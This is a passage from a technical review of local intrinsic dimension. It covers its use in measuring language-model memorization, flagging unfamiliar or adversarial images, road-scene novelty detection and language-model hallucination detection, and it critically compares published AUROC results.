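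Uncounted near-copies are another possibility. Arnold's example of a low-dimensional text, at 2.08, is a passage from a website's privacy policy, while the high-dimensional example, at 9.07, describes hippos and small boats around an African lake. A clause from a privacy policy might occur word for word on five sites and, with a different company name or a missing comma, on thousands more. Arnold counted only exact copies and lists this as a limitation, since near-copies account for most memorized text in large collections. Some boilerplate classed as rarely duplicated may therefore be among the most repeated text in the Pile once near-copies are included.

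Work on how memorization develops fits this explanation. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) compares frequent and rare training sequences that Pythia models memorized. Updates from other training data worked less against the rare sequences than against the frequent ones. Near-copies of the rare sequences elsewhere in the data would have that effect, but the analysis does not show that they caused it.

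A stricter definition of memorization can also reverse the pattern. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) tries to count only what a model could not have predicted from general regularities in text. In a model with 20 million parameters, trained on more text than it could store, the documents with the rarest words were the most memorized. Seventeen of the twenty most memorized documents contained text in languages such as Japanese or Hebrew. This agrees with Arnold's reversal in small models, but the paper did not measure dimension, and text with rare words does not necessarily have high dimension.

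### Loss-based membership tests

The established alternative is to look at how well the model predicts the passage. For a passage of *N* tokens, the loss is the average surprisal:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | earlier tokens)

Models tend to have a lower loss on text they have trained on, and *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes most earlier membership tests as variations on this idea. Membership in the training data does not imply memorization, because a model can train on a passage once and retain almost nothing of it.

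Simple text has a low loss too, so a fair test needs members and non-members of the same kind. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, built such a benchmark for the OLMo 2 models, whose training data are public. They matched the two groups on vocabulary and, where possible, on text quality and date, and removed any non-member that shared 20% or more of its 13-token sequences with the training data. On this benchmark, perplexity, which ranks passages in the same order as the loss, had an average AUROC of 0.65, and only 0.56 on pre-training data. The best unsupervised method, Zlib, reached 0.68. It divides the loss by the passage's compressed file size, much as Ross and colleagues divided an image's dimension by its PNG size.

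Shi and colleagues also trained a classifier on only the words of each passage, without access to the language model being tested. Its AUROC was 0.50, so vocabulary alone did not distinguish the two groups. Arnold's measure doesn't use the tested model either. It depends only on the text and on BERT, so it should also score close to 0.5 on well-matched groups. A higher score would probably reflect a remaining difference between the two sets of texts. On a deliberately mismatched version of the benchmark, the AUROCs of existing tests shifted by up to 0.42.

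A dimension measured in the tested model's own activations could do better, but it may largely duplicate the loss. Viswanathan and colleagues measured 2,244 Pile passages, each cut to 1,024 tokens, in the activations of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B. Passages with higher average surprisal had a higher dimension in all four models, from the early layers onwards. Pedashenko and colleagues instead found almost no correlation between dimension and loss after controlling for length. Length cannot explain the first result, since every passage had the same number of tokens. The two groups used different estimators and different texts, and nobody has yet reconciled their findings. If dimension follows surprisal, it should fall when a model memorizes a passage, because the model now predicts the passage well. The loss would provide the same information with much less computation.

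### Looking inside the model that memorized

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have compared the dimension of memorized and non-memorized passages in the activations of the model that memorized them. Several come close. Viswanathan and colleagues made the right kind of measurement on Pythia, which was trained on the Pile, but did not separate the passages it had memorized from the rest. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) searches a model's activations layer by layer for signs that a passage was in the training data, but it uses trained classifiers rather than dimension. The fine-tuning experiments in *Less is More* did not distinguish training dialogues from held-out ones, and Ruppik and colleagues leave detecting training data to future work.

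In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) report a link with the opposite sign to Arnold's. They tracked the effective rank (the exponential of the spectral entropy) of last-token vectors while Pythia and OLMo models trained. The rank fell at first, then grew two- to threefold, and memorization in Pythia increased during this growth.

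Li and colleagues' findings only appear to conflict with Arnold's. Their effective rank is a linear measure of a whole collection of texts. They define memorization as agreement between the model's probabilities and those implied by the longest matching phrase in the training data. In the questions they used, 89% of those phrases had five tokens or fewer. A model can learn such short phrases without being able to reproduce any passage.

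Data for a direct comparison already exist. For each of two Pythia models, *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) takes 20,000 memorized sequences from a public list and adds 20,000 that the model fails to complete. But simply comparing the dimensions of the two groups would repeat Arnold's problem, because the memorized sequences may be simpler to begin with.

### Training with and without the passage

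In an artificial language, researchers can calculate exactly how much of a model's success comes from general rules. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, used a grammar with 60 words. Encoding a six-word sentence takes 35.4 bits with random guessing and 20.9 bits with a model that has learned the grammar perfectly but memorized no particular sentence. Any further reduction on a training sentence must come from memorizing it. In their experiments, the smallest model stayed close to 20.9 bits, while larger ones eventually fell below it on training sentences and got worse on new ones.

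Nobody can calculate that limit for English, but a model that never saw the passage can stand in for it. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines memorization in this way. It trains many models on random subsets of the data and, for each document, compares the average performance of the models that had it with that of the models that did not. Dimension can take the place of performance. If *d*(*f*, *x*) is the dimension of passage *x* in the activations of model *f*, the effect of training on the passage is

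Δ(*x*) = average *d*(*f*, *x*) with *x* in training − average *d*(*f*, *x*) without it

The complexity of the text contributes equally to both averages, so it cancels when they are compared. If the privacy policy has a dimension of 5 in both groups of models and the travel text has a dimension of 9 in both, then dimension reflects only complexity, even if the models memorized the policy and not the travel text. If the travel text instead has a dimension of 9 in the models that did not train on it and 7 in those that did, memorization has affected its dimension.

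*Hubble* (2025) provides suitable models, so no new training is needed. Its core models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens, each in a standard version and a version with extra passages inserted into its training data. A researcher would feed both versions the same full text, because if each wrote its own continuation, the measurements would come from different texts. The layer, estimator and number of neighbours would also have to stay fixed, and the passages should have at least 500 tokens. Two models can differ in dimension for reasons unrelated to the inserted text, so the researcher would also need to measure similar passages that neither version saw. Subtracting the average change on those passages from the change on the inserted ones leaves the effect of insertion. The researcher could then use the extraction test to check whether dimension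 falls only on passages that the model can recite, and use the change in loss to check whether dimension adds any information that loss doesn't already provide.

Even if memorization lowers a passage's dimension, the effect might be too small to detect using a single model. Suppose the drop is 0.5. The dimensions of Tulchinskii and colleagues' Wikipedia passages had a standard deviation of 1.0. If the values follow a normal distribution with that spread, the AUROC would be only about 0.64, no better than perplexity on OLMo-Detect. Comparing each passage's dimension in one model with its dimension in a second model removes most of this variation. A developer who cannot afford to train a twin could try an earlier checkpoint, as Kim and Lee did for images, provided it was saved before the model memorized the passage.

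## Flagging unfamiliar images

An image classifier assigns a class to every image, including images that fit none of its classes. An out-of-distribution detector runs alongside the classifier and tries to flag these images. The simplest dimension-based detector estimates a new image's local intrinsic dimension using training images as the reference set, and treats a high value as a sign that the image is unfamiliar.

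### Why an outlier can score high or low

With four neighbours, the maximum-likelihood estimate is 3 divided by the sum of the logarithms of *r*₄/*r*₁, *r*₄/*r*₂ and *r*₄/*r*₃. Four invented inputs show how it behaves:

| Input | Distances to its four nearest neighbours | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 1, 1.2, 1.5, 2 | 2.0 |
| Outlier far from a compact cluster | 10, 10.1, 10.2, 10.4 | 34 |
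| Outlier among scattered points | 10, 12, 15, 20 | 2.0 |
| Image with a near-duplicate in the reference set | 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 | 0.6 |

For the outlier far from a cluster, the logarithms are 0.039, 0.029 and 0.019. They add up to 0.088, so the estimate is 3/0.088, or about 34. It is high because the cluster's members are about equally far from the outlier. If many neighbours are spread evenly between distances *R* and *R* + *w*, and *w* is much smaller than *R*, the average logarithm is about *w*/(2*R*) and the estimate is about 2*R*/*w*. Moving the outlier twice as far from the same cluster therefore roughly doubles the estimate.

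The outlier among scattered points is ten times as far from its neighbours as the ordinary image is, but it gets the same estimate because the estimator uses only ratios of distances. This could easily happen in practice, such as when an unfamiliar image's nearest neighbours come from several classes at different distances. A near-duplicate in the reference set can also prevent an unfamiliar image from being flagged. If the set contains one frame of an unusual video, the next frame will get a very low score.

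False alarms are possible too, since an ordinary image in a region that really is 34-dimensional scores as high as the distant outlier.

### Four rival scores

A dimension estimate is worth computing only if it adds something to simpler scores. Four of these come up repeatedly.

The distance to the *k*th neighbour needs the same reference set as the dimension estimate, and it separates both outliers from the ordinary image in the table above. The distance is 2 for the ordinary image and the near-duplicate, 10.4 for the outlier far from a cluster, and 20 for the outlier among scattered points.

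A theoretical result also supports keeping absolute distance. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that an algorithm trained only on in-distribution data can learn to detect unfamiliar data that always lie more than some fixed distance from the in-distribution data. It can accept every input within that distance of a training example and flag the rest. If the two kinds of data are only guaranteed not to overlap, no algorithm can learn to separate them in every case.

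The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a representation *z* is from the mean *μ* of the training data, relative to how much the data vary in each direction. With *C* as the covariance matrix, it is

*M*(*z*) = √[(*z* − *μ*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)]

If the coordinates are uncorrelated, this divides each deviation by the coordinate's standard deviation. A deviation of 5 then counts as 0.5 if the standard deviation is 10, and as 5 if it is 1. Detectors for classifiers usually compute the distance to each class mean and keep the smallest.

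The residual is the distance from a representation to a flat subspace fitted to the training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding*, Sjögren and Trygg (2021) choose the subspace's dimension to cover a fixed share of the variance, then compare each new image's residual with those of held-out ordinary images. Movement within the subspace doesn't change the residual. If the training data lie on a flat sheet, a point two metres above the sheet has a residual of two metres, but a point a kilometre away in the plane of the sheet has a residual of zero.

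Energy needs no stored images. It uses only the classifier's logits, the raw outputs *f*꜀ that the classifier converts into class probabilities:

*E* = −log Σ exp(*f*꜀)

Logits of 10, 2 and 1 give an energy of about −10, and logits of 1, 1 and 1 give about −2.1. The higher energy suggests an unfamiliar image, because no class stands out. Energy can miss unfamiliar images, because a classifier can be confidently wrong about an image far from all its training data.

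### Adversarial images

Much of the work on dimension as a sign of unfamiliarity comes from the computer scientist Michael Houle and his co-authors. *Intrinsic Dimensional Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data* (von Brünken, Houle and Zimek, 2015) takes a classic type of outlier score, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, and replaces density with dimension. *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection* (Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) cites later evidence that outliers tend to have high local dimension in practice.

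Ma and colleagues applied the idea to adversarial images, which they expected to lie slightly off the manifold of normal data. Their detector computes one dimension estimate per image at each layer of the classifier, or 26 for the CIFAR-10 network. Each estimate used the image's 20 or 30 nearest neighbours in a random batch of 100 normal images.

With so few neighbours, the sampling error is about 20%, and a neighbourhood that contains a fifth of the reference set is not very local. Ma and colleagues compensated by training a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to combine the estimates from all the layers. They trained it on normal images, adversarial images, and images with random noise of the same size as the attacker's changes.

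The dimension-based detector had an AUROC of 0.976 to 0.992 on three datasets against the strongest of five attacks, compared with 0.907 to 0.954 for a detector that combined density with the classifier's uncertainty. Against the simplest attack on CIFAR-10, the dimension-based detector's AUROC was only 0.82. Most of the signal was in the last layers, where adversarial images had higher dimension estimates than normal ones. Noisy images had about the same estimates as normal ones, so the score did not respond to every small change.

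Ma and colleagues also tried an attack designed to both fool the classifier and lower the dimension estimate, but it failed at least 95% of the time. Later attackers who took the detector into account did defeat it. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) report in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* that dimension was also ineffective at detecting adversarial images made using a different network. The high AUROCs therefore apply to a few known attacks on a known network and are weak evidence of security.

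### Dimension as a correction to distance

Anderberg and colleagues use dimension in a way that avoids the problem of the outlier among scattered points. Their method, dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO), compares distances and uses dimension only to interpret the comparison. Write *r*(*x*) for the distance from a point *x* to its *k*th neighbour. The score of an input *q* is the average, over its *k* nearest neighbours *o*, of

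(*r*(*q*) / *r*(*o*))^*d*(*o*)

where *d*(*o*) is the estimated dimension at the neighbour, not at the input itself.

The formula follows from the growth rule for balls. A ball of radius *r*(*o*) around the neighbour contains *k* points. Enlarging it to radius *r*(*q*) multiplies the number of points in it by (*r*(*q*)/*r*(*o*))^*d*(*o*). A ball of radius *r*(*q*) around the input contains *k* points, so the formula gives how many times denser the data are around the neighbour than around the input.

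An input whose *k*th neighbour is 20% farther away than usual has an unremarkable score of about 1.4 (1.2²) in a two-dimensional region, but a score of about 38 (1.2²⁰) in a 20-dimensional region. The simplified local outlier factor, a popular older method, uses an exponent of one everywhere and would give a score of 1.2 in both cases.

DAO also handles the outlier among scattered points. Suppose the outlier's neighbours lie in a two-dimensional region and each is at distance 2 from its own fourth neighbour. The outlier then scores (20/2)² = 100, while the ordinary image scores 1.

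Anderberg and colleagues first tested DAO on artificial data with two clusters, one with 8 dimensions and the other with between 2 and 32. When both had 8, DAO, the simplified local outlier factor, the original local outlier factor and the plain *k*th-neighbour distance all did equally well. As the difference in dimension grew, only DAO kept its accuracy. The AUROC of the *k*th-neighbour distance fell behind DAO's by almost 0.01 for each dimension of difference. Distances are larger in the higher-dimensional cluster, so a single distance threshold flags too many of that cluster's ordinary points.

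On 393 real datasets, DAO had the best average rank by a wide margin. Its advantage tended to be larger where local dimension varied more within the dataset, although the correlations were weak (0.14 to 0.34). But the score reported for each method uses the neighbourhood size that gave the highest AUROC on the labelled data, which nobody could choose in advance. DAO has a second neighbourhood size for its dimension estimate, so it probably had more chances to fit the labels. Also, 350 of the datasets come from one collection, and many are tables of measurements rather than neural representations.

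The maximum-likelihood estimator of dimension worked well, but TwoNN lost some accuracy when the clusters differed in dimension. LIDL, which estimates dimension from trained density models, sometimes did worse than ignoring dimension altogether. Anderberg and colleagues suspect that these models learn mainly from ordinary points and describe the regions around outliers poorly. The extra computation time was modest, with 1,600 points taking 0.095 seconds compared with about 0.064 for the other methods.

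### Learning a dataset instead of unfamiliarity

A detector trained on unfamiliar images may learn to recognize those particular images. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured this effect on 11 ImageNet classifiers and 6 CIFAR-100 architectures. They trained two versions of each detector and tested both on the same images. One version trained on other images from the same unfamiliar dataset as the test images, and the other trained only on different unfamiliar datasets.

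| Detector | AUROC, ImageNet | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score, trained on the same unfamiliar dataset | 0.989 | 0.945 |
| Linear score, trained on other unfamiliar datasets | 0.917 | 0.747 |
| Score with no training on unfamiliar images | 0.891 | 0.808 |

VarRatio, an untrained score, is high when an image is far from its nearest class mean and its Mahalanobis distances to the different classes are nearly equal. Nearly equal distances also raise a local dimension estimate, but VarRatio measures distances to class means rather than to individual neighbours. On CIFAR-100, the linear score, which uses all the features in the classifier's last hidden layer, did worse than VarRatio when it was trained on unfamiliar images and tested on images from a new source.

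Lee and Kang did not test intrinsic dimension, but their warning applies to any dimension-based detector that learns from examples. Ma and colleagues ran a comparable check on CIFAR-10 by training their detector on the simplest attack and testing it on the other four. The average AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.94 for detectors trained and tested on the same attack. The signal carried over fairly well, but all five attacks make small changes to the same images, and a new dataset differs much more.

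### The likelihood paradox

Another way to find unfamiliar images is to use a generative model that can compute the probability density of any image, such as a diffusion model or a normalizing flow. A normalizing flow turns random numbers into an image through a series of reversible steps. Training raises the density of the training images, so an unfamiliar image should have a low density.

The opposite often happens. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers, yet it gives photographs of them a higher density than CIFAR-10's own pictures of animals and vehicles. Using low density to detect the house numbers gives an AUROC of 0.063 here, which means it ranks the two groups almost perfectly in the wrong order.

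*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains this with intrinsic dimension. Density is probability per unit of volume, so a region with a small enough volume can have a very high density but almost no probability. A region with fewer dimensions has much less volume, because the model's output hardly varies in the missing directions.

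They illustrate this with a model that has two Gaussian clusters in three-dimensional space. The main cluster has a standard deviation of *σ* in two directions and a much smaller one, *ε*, in the remaining direction. The foreign cluster has *σ* in one direction and *ε* in two, and receives only a tiny share *δ* of the probability. The density at the centre of a Gaussian is proportional to its share of the probability divided by the product of its standard deviations. The foreign centre is therefore denser than the main one by a factor of about

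*δσ*/*ε*

With *σ* = 1, *ε* = 0.0001 and *δ* = 0.001, only one sample in a thousand comes from the foreign cluster, but its centre is ten times as dense.

Each further missing direction multiplies the density by another *σ*/*ε*, so the effect can be enormous for images. If the foreign images have 20 fewer dimensions and *σ*/*ε* is only 10, the density rises by a factor of 10²⁰. Even if the model would produce such an image only once in 10¹⁵ attempts, the density there would be about 100,000 times higher than at ordinary images.

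This also explains why the paradox occurs only when the foreign images are simpler than the training images. If the foreign images had more dimensions, a high density would mean a high probability, and the model would generate them. The argument does not explain why the model assigns density to these regions at all. Kamkari and colleagues point to earlier work, which found that flows mainly capture fine local detail and correlations between neighbouring pixels, both of which simple foreign images can share.

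### A test with two thresholds

The explanation suggests accepting an image only if its density and dimension are both high, and flagging it otherwise. An image with high density but low dimension is flagged because the model gives the region around it almost no probability.

This rule uses the dimension of the model manifold at the new image. A neighbour-based estimate would need generated images close to the new one, but the model produces none. Kamkari and colleagues, who also developed FLIPD, used the normal bundle method for diffusion models. For flows, they counted the directions in which the image changes noticeably when the random numbers change. They set the cut-off that each count needs by matching local PCA estimates on the training data.

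The results below are AUROCs, with density alone first and the two-threshold test second:

| Training images | Foreign images | Normalizing flow | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.063, 0.936 | 0.064, 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 0.391, 0.655 | 0.360, 0.648 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.073, 0.951 | 0.240, 0.912 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.987, 0.987 | 0.996, 0.996 |

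The large gains on house numbers and digits are good evidence for the explanation. The result for faces is poor, perhaps because faces are not much simpler than the photographs in CIFAR-10. The normalized autoencoder, a model designed to detect unfamiliar images, had an AUROC of 0.887 on faces.

However, these figures overstate what a user could achieve. With two thresholds, many combinations give the same false positive rate, and the AUROC here uses the best combination at each rate. Finding that combination requires examples of the foreign images. The calculation also includes combinations in which the dimension threshold never flags anything, so the two-threshold test can't score lower than density alone. This guarantees its perfect record on the easy case in the last row. A fair test would fix both thresholds using only in-distribution images.

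Visual complexity is again a rival explanation. An older method adjusts the density by how well the image compresses. With the same flows, it had an AUROC of 0.835 on house numbers and 0.939 on digits. The dimension-based test was better on both, but only slightly on digits. On the easy case of CIFAR-10 images given to a model of house numbers, the compression method had an AUROC of only 0.771.

### Unfamiliar objects on the road

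In images from a self-driving car, the unfamiliar object is usually a small part of the picture, such as an animal or a lost tyre on an ordinary road. Segmentation networks assign a class to every pixel, so a novelty detector for them must also score every pixel. Estimating intrinsic dimension at each pixel would require about two million neighbour searches for one high-resolution image.

Udayangani, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *SupLID*, make this affordable and combine the estimate with the network's own confidence. They used a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of 2,975 street scenes with 19 classes such as road, car and pedestrian. SupLID doesn't change the network. It works as follows:

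1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are small patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. With about 200 pixels per patch, an image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels has roughly 10,500 of them. Each superpixel has a representation of 304 numbers from the network's second-to-last layer.

2. Build the reference set once, before deployment. For each class, estimate the local dimension of the superpixels in the training images and keep the 400 with the lowest values. This leaves 7,600 stored vectors instead of about 31 million.

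3. Multiply each stored vector by its own dimension estimate. This moves the vectors away from the familiar data they came from.

4. For a new image, estimate each superpixel's local dimension from its 400 nearest neighbours among the altered vectors.

5. Multiply this estimate by the classifier's average confidence over the superpixel, for example its negative energy. A low product marks the superpixel as unfamiliar.

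Multiplying the stored vectors reverses the usual relationship, so a high dimension now indicates a familiar superpixel. Udayangani and colleagues reason that the altered vectors form a neighbourhood unlike the training data, so familiar superpixels no longer fit into it and need more dimensions. This explanation is only intuitive, since an unfamiliar superpixel could be just as far from the altered vectors. The estimate is also less local than its name implies, because it uses 400 neighbours, as many as the reference set holds for a whole class.

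Averaged over five benchmarks, SupLID raised the AUROC from 0.884 for energy alone to 0.916. At the threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar pixels, the false positive rate fell from 40% to 33%. But on the Fishyscapes benchmark's photographs of real objects lost on roads, the false positive rate rose from 42% to 50%.

On another benchmark, SegmentMeIfYouCan, the false positive rate fell from 73% to 35% for large unfamiliar objects and from 16% to 12% for small obstacles. These results are the most convincing because the developers could not see the test images.

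SupLID is fast enough for video. On an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor, it processed more than 20 images per second, taking less than 46 milliseconds for each. A method that reconstructs the image and looks for differences took almost a second per image.

### How much of the gain comes from dimension

SupLID differs from energy alone in several ways, so its overall improvement does not measure the value of dimension. Udayangani and colleagues also tested the parts separately. The table gives averages over the same five benchmarks:

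| Score | AUROC | False positive rate when catching 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Energy for each pixel | 0.884 | 40.3% |
| Energy averaged over superpixels | 0.887 | 40.1% |
| Dimension alone, original stored vectors | 0.809 | 54.2% |
| Dimension alone, altered stored vectors | 0.855 | 50.2% |
| Energy times average neighbour distance | 0.897 | 38.9% |
| Energy times dimension, random reference set | 0.908 | 35.5% |
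| Full SupLID | 0.916 | 33.3% |

Dimension alone is a worse detector than the classifier's energy, even with the altered vectors. Smoothing over superpixels adds 0.003 to the AUROC of energy. Multiplying the smoothed energy by the average distance to the neighbours adds another 0.010, and replacing that distance with dimension adds a further 0.019, so more than half of the total gain comes from using dimension instead of distance. Choosing low-dimensional rather than random examples for the reference set accounts for 0.008.

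This is the most direct evidence that local dimension can add something to both a classifier's confidence and neighbour distance, but it is fairly weak. The advantage over distance comes almost entirely from two benchmarks of only 10 and 60 images, where it was about 0.05. On both Fishyscapes benchmarks, distance did slightly better than dimension. The comparison may also be unfair to distance, since it uses a reference set and a rescaling designed for dimension. Plain neighbour distance with a reference set chosen in the same way averaged an AUROC of only 0.776, and Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.312 on small obstacles, far worse than guessing. These results suggest that the set-up suits both scores badly.

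The benefit also shrinks as the underlying detector improves. Udayangani and colleagues applied SupLID to several networks that other researchers had retrained to recognize unfamiliar objects. For one of these, PEBAL, the average AUROC rose from 0.944 to 0.960. For the strongest, RPL, it stayed at 0.986, and the false positive rate rose slightly, from 5.7% to 5.8%. Retraining thus helped far more than adding SupLID to the original network, which still had a false positive rate of 33%. SupLID is mainly useful to someone who can't retrain their segmentation network.

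## Flagging wrong answers and hostile prompts in language models

A language model can give a wrong answer to an ordinary question, so an error detector has to examine the answer. Checking only for unfamiliar inputs will miss many mistakes. Yin and colleagues proposed scoring an answer by the local intrinsic dimension of its last token, treating a high value as a sign of error, as with malformed pictures of hands. Their results were promising, but a 2026 re-test on newer models found the score little better than guessing.

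### Scoring an answer by its dimension

Yin and colleagues assume that human writing has a regular structure, which keeps its representations on a low-dimensional manifold. They suggest that a true answer stays close to natural language. When a model hallucinates an answer, it combines a human-written question with text from its own, more complicated distribution. They expect this mixture to vary in more directions, which would raise the estimated intrinsic dimension.

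Two Llama-2 models answered 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. TriviaQA and HotpotQA questions must be answered from memory, while CoQA and TydiQA supply a passage that contains the answer. The maximum-likelihood estimator then estimated the intrinsic dimension at each answer's last-token representation, using 500 neighbours from the same dataset. Computing the score requires no labelled examples.

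The estimator assumes even density, which is unlikely across a quarter of the data. A correction for this extrapolates the estimate to radius zero and gives less weight to neighbourhood sizes at which random resamples of the answers give different estimates. It raised the average AUROC by only about 0.01.

To choose a layer, they sum the local dimension estimates for all the answers at each layer and use the layer after the one with the highest total. They chose this rule because detection accuracy rose and fell across the layers much as dimension did, but one or two layers later. Joshi and colleagues provide a possible reason for looking near the peak. In most of the 28 open models they tested on multiple-choice questions, dimension peaked close to the layer at which the model settled on an answer.

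The strongest competitor was semantic entropy, which samples ten answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how widely they spread over the groups. Averaged over the four datasets, the corrected dimension score had an AUROC of 0.746 on the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.694 for semantic entropy. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.764 and 0.736. The dimension score requires only one answer per question, but it also requires a stored reference set.

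Dimension's advantage over semantic entropy disappeared when Yin and colleagues added five worked examples to the prompts for TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Without the examples, dimension led on these two datasets by an average of 0.049 for the smaller model and 0.040 for the larger one. With them, it led by 0.005 for the smaller model and trailed by 0.003 for the larger. Worked examples make answers more uniform in form, so part of the original advantage may have come from differences in form, such as whether an answer stops cleanly or rambles.

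### Mixed text and unfamiliar text

To test the mixing hypothesis, Yin and colleagues gave the model the first part of a correct answer and let it write the rest. One question asked who played the title role in the Flint films. The model's own answer, John Cusack, had a dimension of 5.05 at the last token, and the correct answer, James Coburn, had 4.79. Given "James", the model continued with "Garner", and this mixed answer had a dimension of 6.98. The mixed answer had the highest last-token dimension in all five examples they print.

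Several of these mixed answers are odd strings, such as "The Admirable Bertiel", so the estimate may reflect their strangeness rather than the mixing. Mixing alone also can't explain why wrong answers would score higher than right ones, since a right answer is still a model's continuation of a human question.

Yin and colleagues also tested the score with neighbours taken from a different dataset than the answers being scored. The AUROC averaged 0.740 over the twelve mismatched pairs of datasets, compared with 0.751 when the datasets matched. Right and wrong answers are equally unlike a reference set from another dataset, yet the score separated them almost as well. It therefore can't work mainly by detecting novelty relative to the reference set.

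The AUROC rose with the number of neighbours and was highest when they included nearly the whole dataset. At that size the estimate is no longer local. It measures how similar the answer's distances to all the other answers are, which largely depends on how far the answer lies from the bulk of the data. Distance from the dataset's mean, or the length of the vector, might work equally well, but the baselines included neither.

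Sampling noise explains little of the remaining error. On TriviaQA, the uncorrected dimension estimate was about 9.4 for correct answers and 12.4 for wrong ones. With 500 neighbours the sampling error is about 4.5%, so if all answers in each group had the same dimension, the AUROC would be close to 1. The actual AUROC was about 0.75, so dimension must vary within each group for reasons unrelated to correctness, and answer length is an obvious candidate.

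### Grading by word overlap

Yin and colleagues labelled an answer correct if its ROUGE-L score was at least 0.5. ROUGE-L measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer:

ROUGE-L = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

If the reference is "James Coburn", the answer "It was James Coburn" scores 4/6, or 0.67. The answer "The title role in the Flint films was played by James Coburn" scores 4/14, or 0.29, and counts as wrong. A detector that gives long answers high scores will therefore appear to find errors.

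Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, measured how much this inflates published results. They graded answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to questions from three datasets, using both ROUGE-L, with a threshold of 0.3, and GPT-4o mini as a judge. People who checked 200 of the answers confirmed 40% of the errors reported by ROUGE-L and 74% of those reported by the judge. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two graders disagreed, so ROUGE-L would do better on typical answers.

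Several detectors looked much worse with the judge's labels. For Mistral on a set of real Google queries, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues call this a 45.9% drop, but they divide by the lower number. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. Semantic entropy was more stable. Its average rose slightly for Llama and fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral.

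Effective rank, a linear measure of dimension, is the most relevant detector in the comparison. Its AUROC for Mistral on the same queries fell from 0.925 to 0.678. Its correlation with answer length was 0.76 for Llama and 0.80 for Mistral. A set of *n* vectors can't have an effective rank above *n*, so any such measure computed over an answer's tokens will tend to grow with length.

Counting the tokens in an answer, which doesn't require the model's activations, flagged wrong answers about as well as effective rank did. With five worked examples in the prompt and answers labeled by the judge, the average AUROC for Llama was 0.678 for effective rank and 0.671 for answer length. For Mistral the figures were 0.697 and 0.693. Length is partly a real signal, because wrong answers tended to be longer even by the judge's labels.

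Janiak and colleagues did not test the nearest-neighbour score. Yin and colleagues had already checked it with a second kind of grader, a model that decides whether the reference answer implies the generated one. With these labels, dimension had an AUROC of 0.781 on TriviaQA without worked examples, against 0.758 for the best uncertainty-based method. On CoQA the figures were 0.735 and 0.671. Word overlap therefore doesn't account for the whole result. But this grader can also penalize length, because "James Coburn" doesn't imply "James Coburn, who was born in Nebraska".

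### Choosing a layer for a trained classifier

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, use intrinsic dimension only to choose which layer's representations to train a small classifier on, using answers labelled right or wrong. They estimate one dimension per layer with TwoNN from the whole dataset, right and wrong answers together, so the estimate can't flag an individual answer.

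The dimension often has two peaks, one in the middle layers and a higher one near the output. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first reflects the meaning of the text and the second reflects details needed to predict the next word. Osman and colleagues' finding that a late peak can be an artefact of final words is another reason to avoid the second. The rule, called the first effective peak of intrinsic dimension, works as follows:

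1. Find every layer whose dimension is higher than that of its immediate neighbours.

2. Starting from the earliest peak, look ahead a fixed number of layers, usually seven. Reject the peak if the dimension rises at every step from the next layer to the end of that window and finishes above the peak.

3. Use the earliest peak that remains, or the first peak if none does.

Suppose eight layers have dimensions of 8, 10, 9, 11, 13, 12, 10 and 15, and the window is three layers. The peak at layer 2 fails because the next three values rise from 9 to 13 and end above 10. The peak at layer 5 passes because the dimension falls after it. Choosing the highest dimension would instead select layer 8.

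Wang and colleagues tested the rule on five question-answering datasets, with 9,000 training answers each. They counted exact matches with the reference as correct and used a language model to judge the rest. They also ran the score of Yin and colleagues on the same answers. The table gives average AUROCs for the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, first with full answers and then with everything after the first sentence removed:

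| Method | Llama, full | Llama, first sentence | Mistral, full | Mistral, first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local dimension of the answer | 0.530 | 0.584 | 0.558 | 0.563 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.531 | 0.749 | 0.656 | 0.658 |
| Classifier, layer with highest dimension | 0.684 | 0.850 | 0.807 | 0.840 |
| Classifier, layer with lowest validation loss | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.846 | 0.866 |
| Classifier, first effective peak | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.853 | 0.869 |

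The first-peak rule clearly beats choosing the layer with the highest dimension. Its advantage over choosing by validation loss, the classifier's error on labelled answers kept out of training, is at most 0.007. Validation loss is an easy alternative because anyone training the classifier already has labels. The first-peak rule saves about 20 seconds of computation across all 32 layers.

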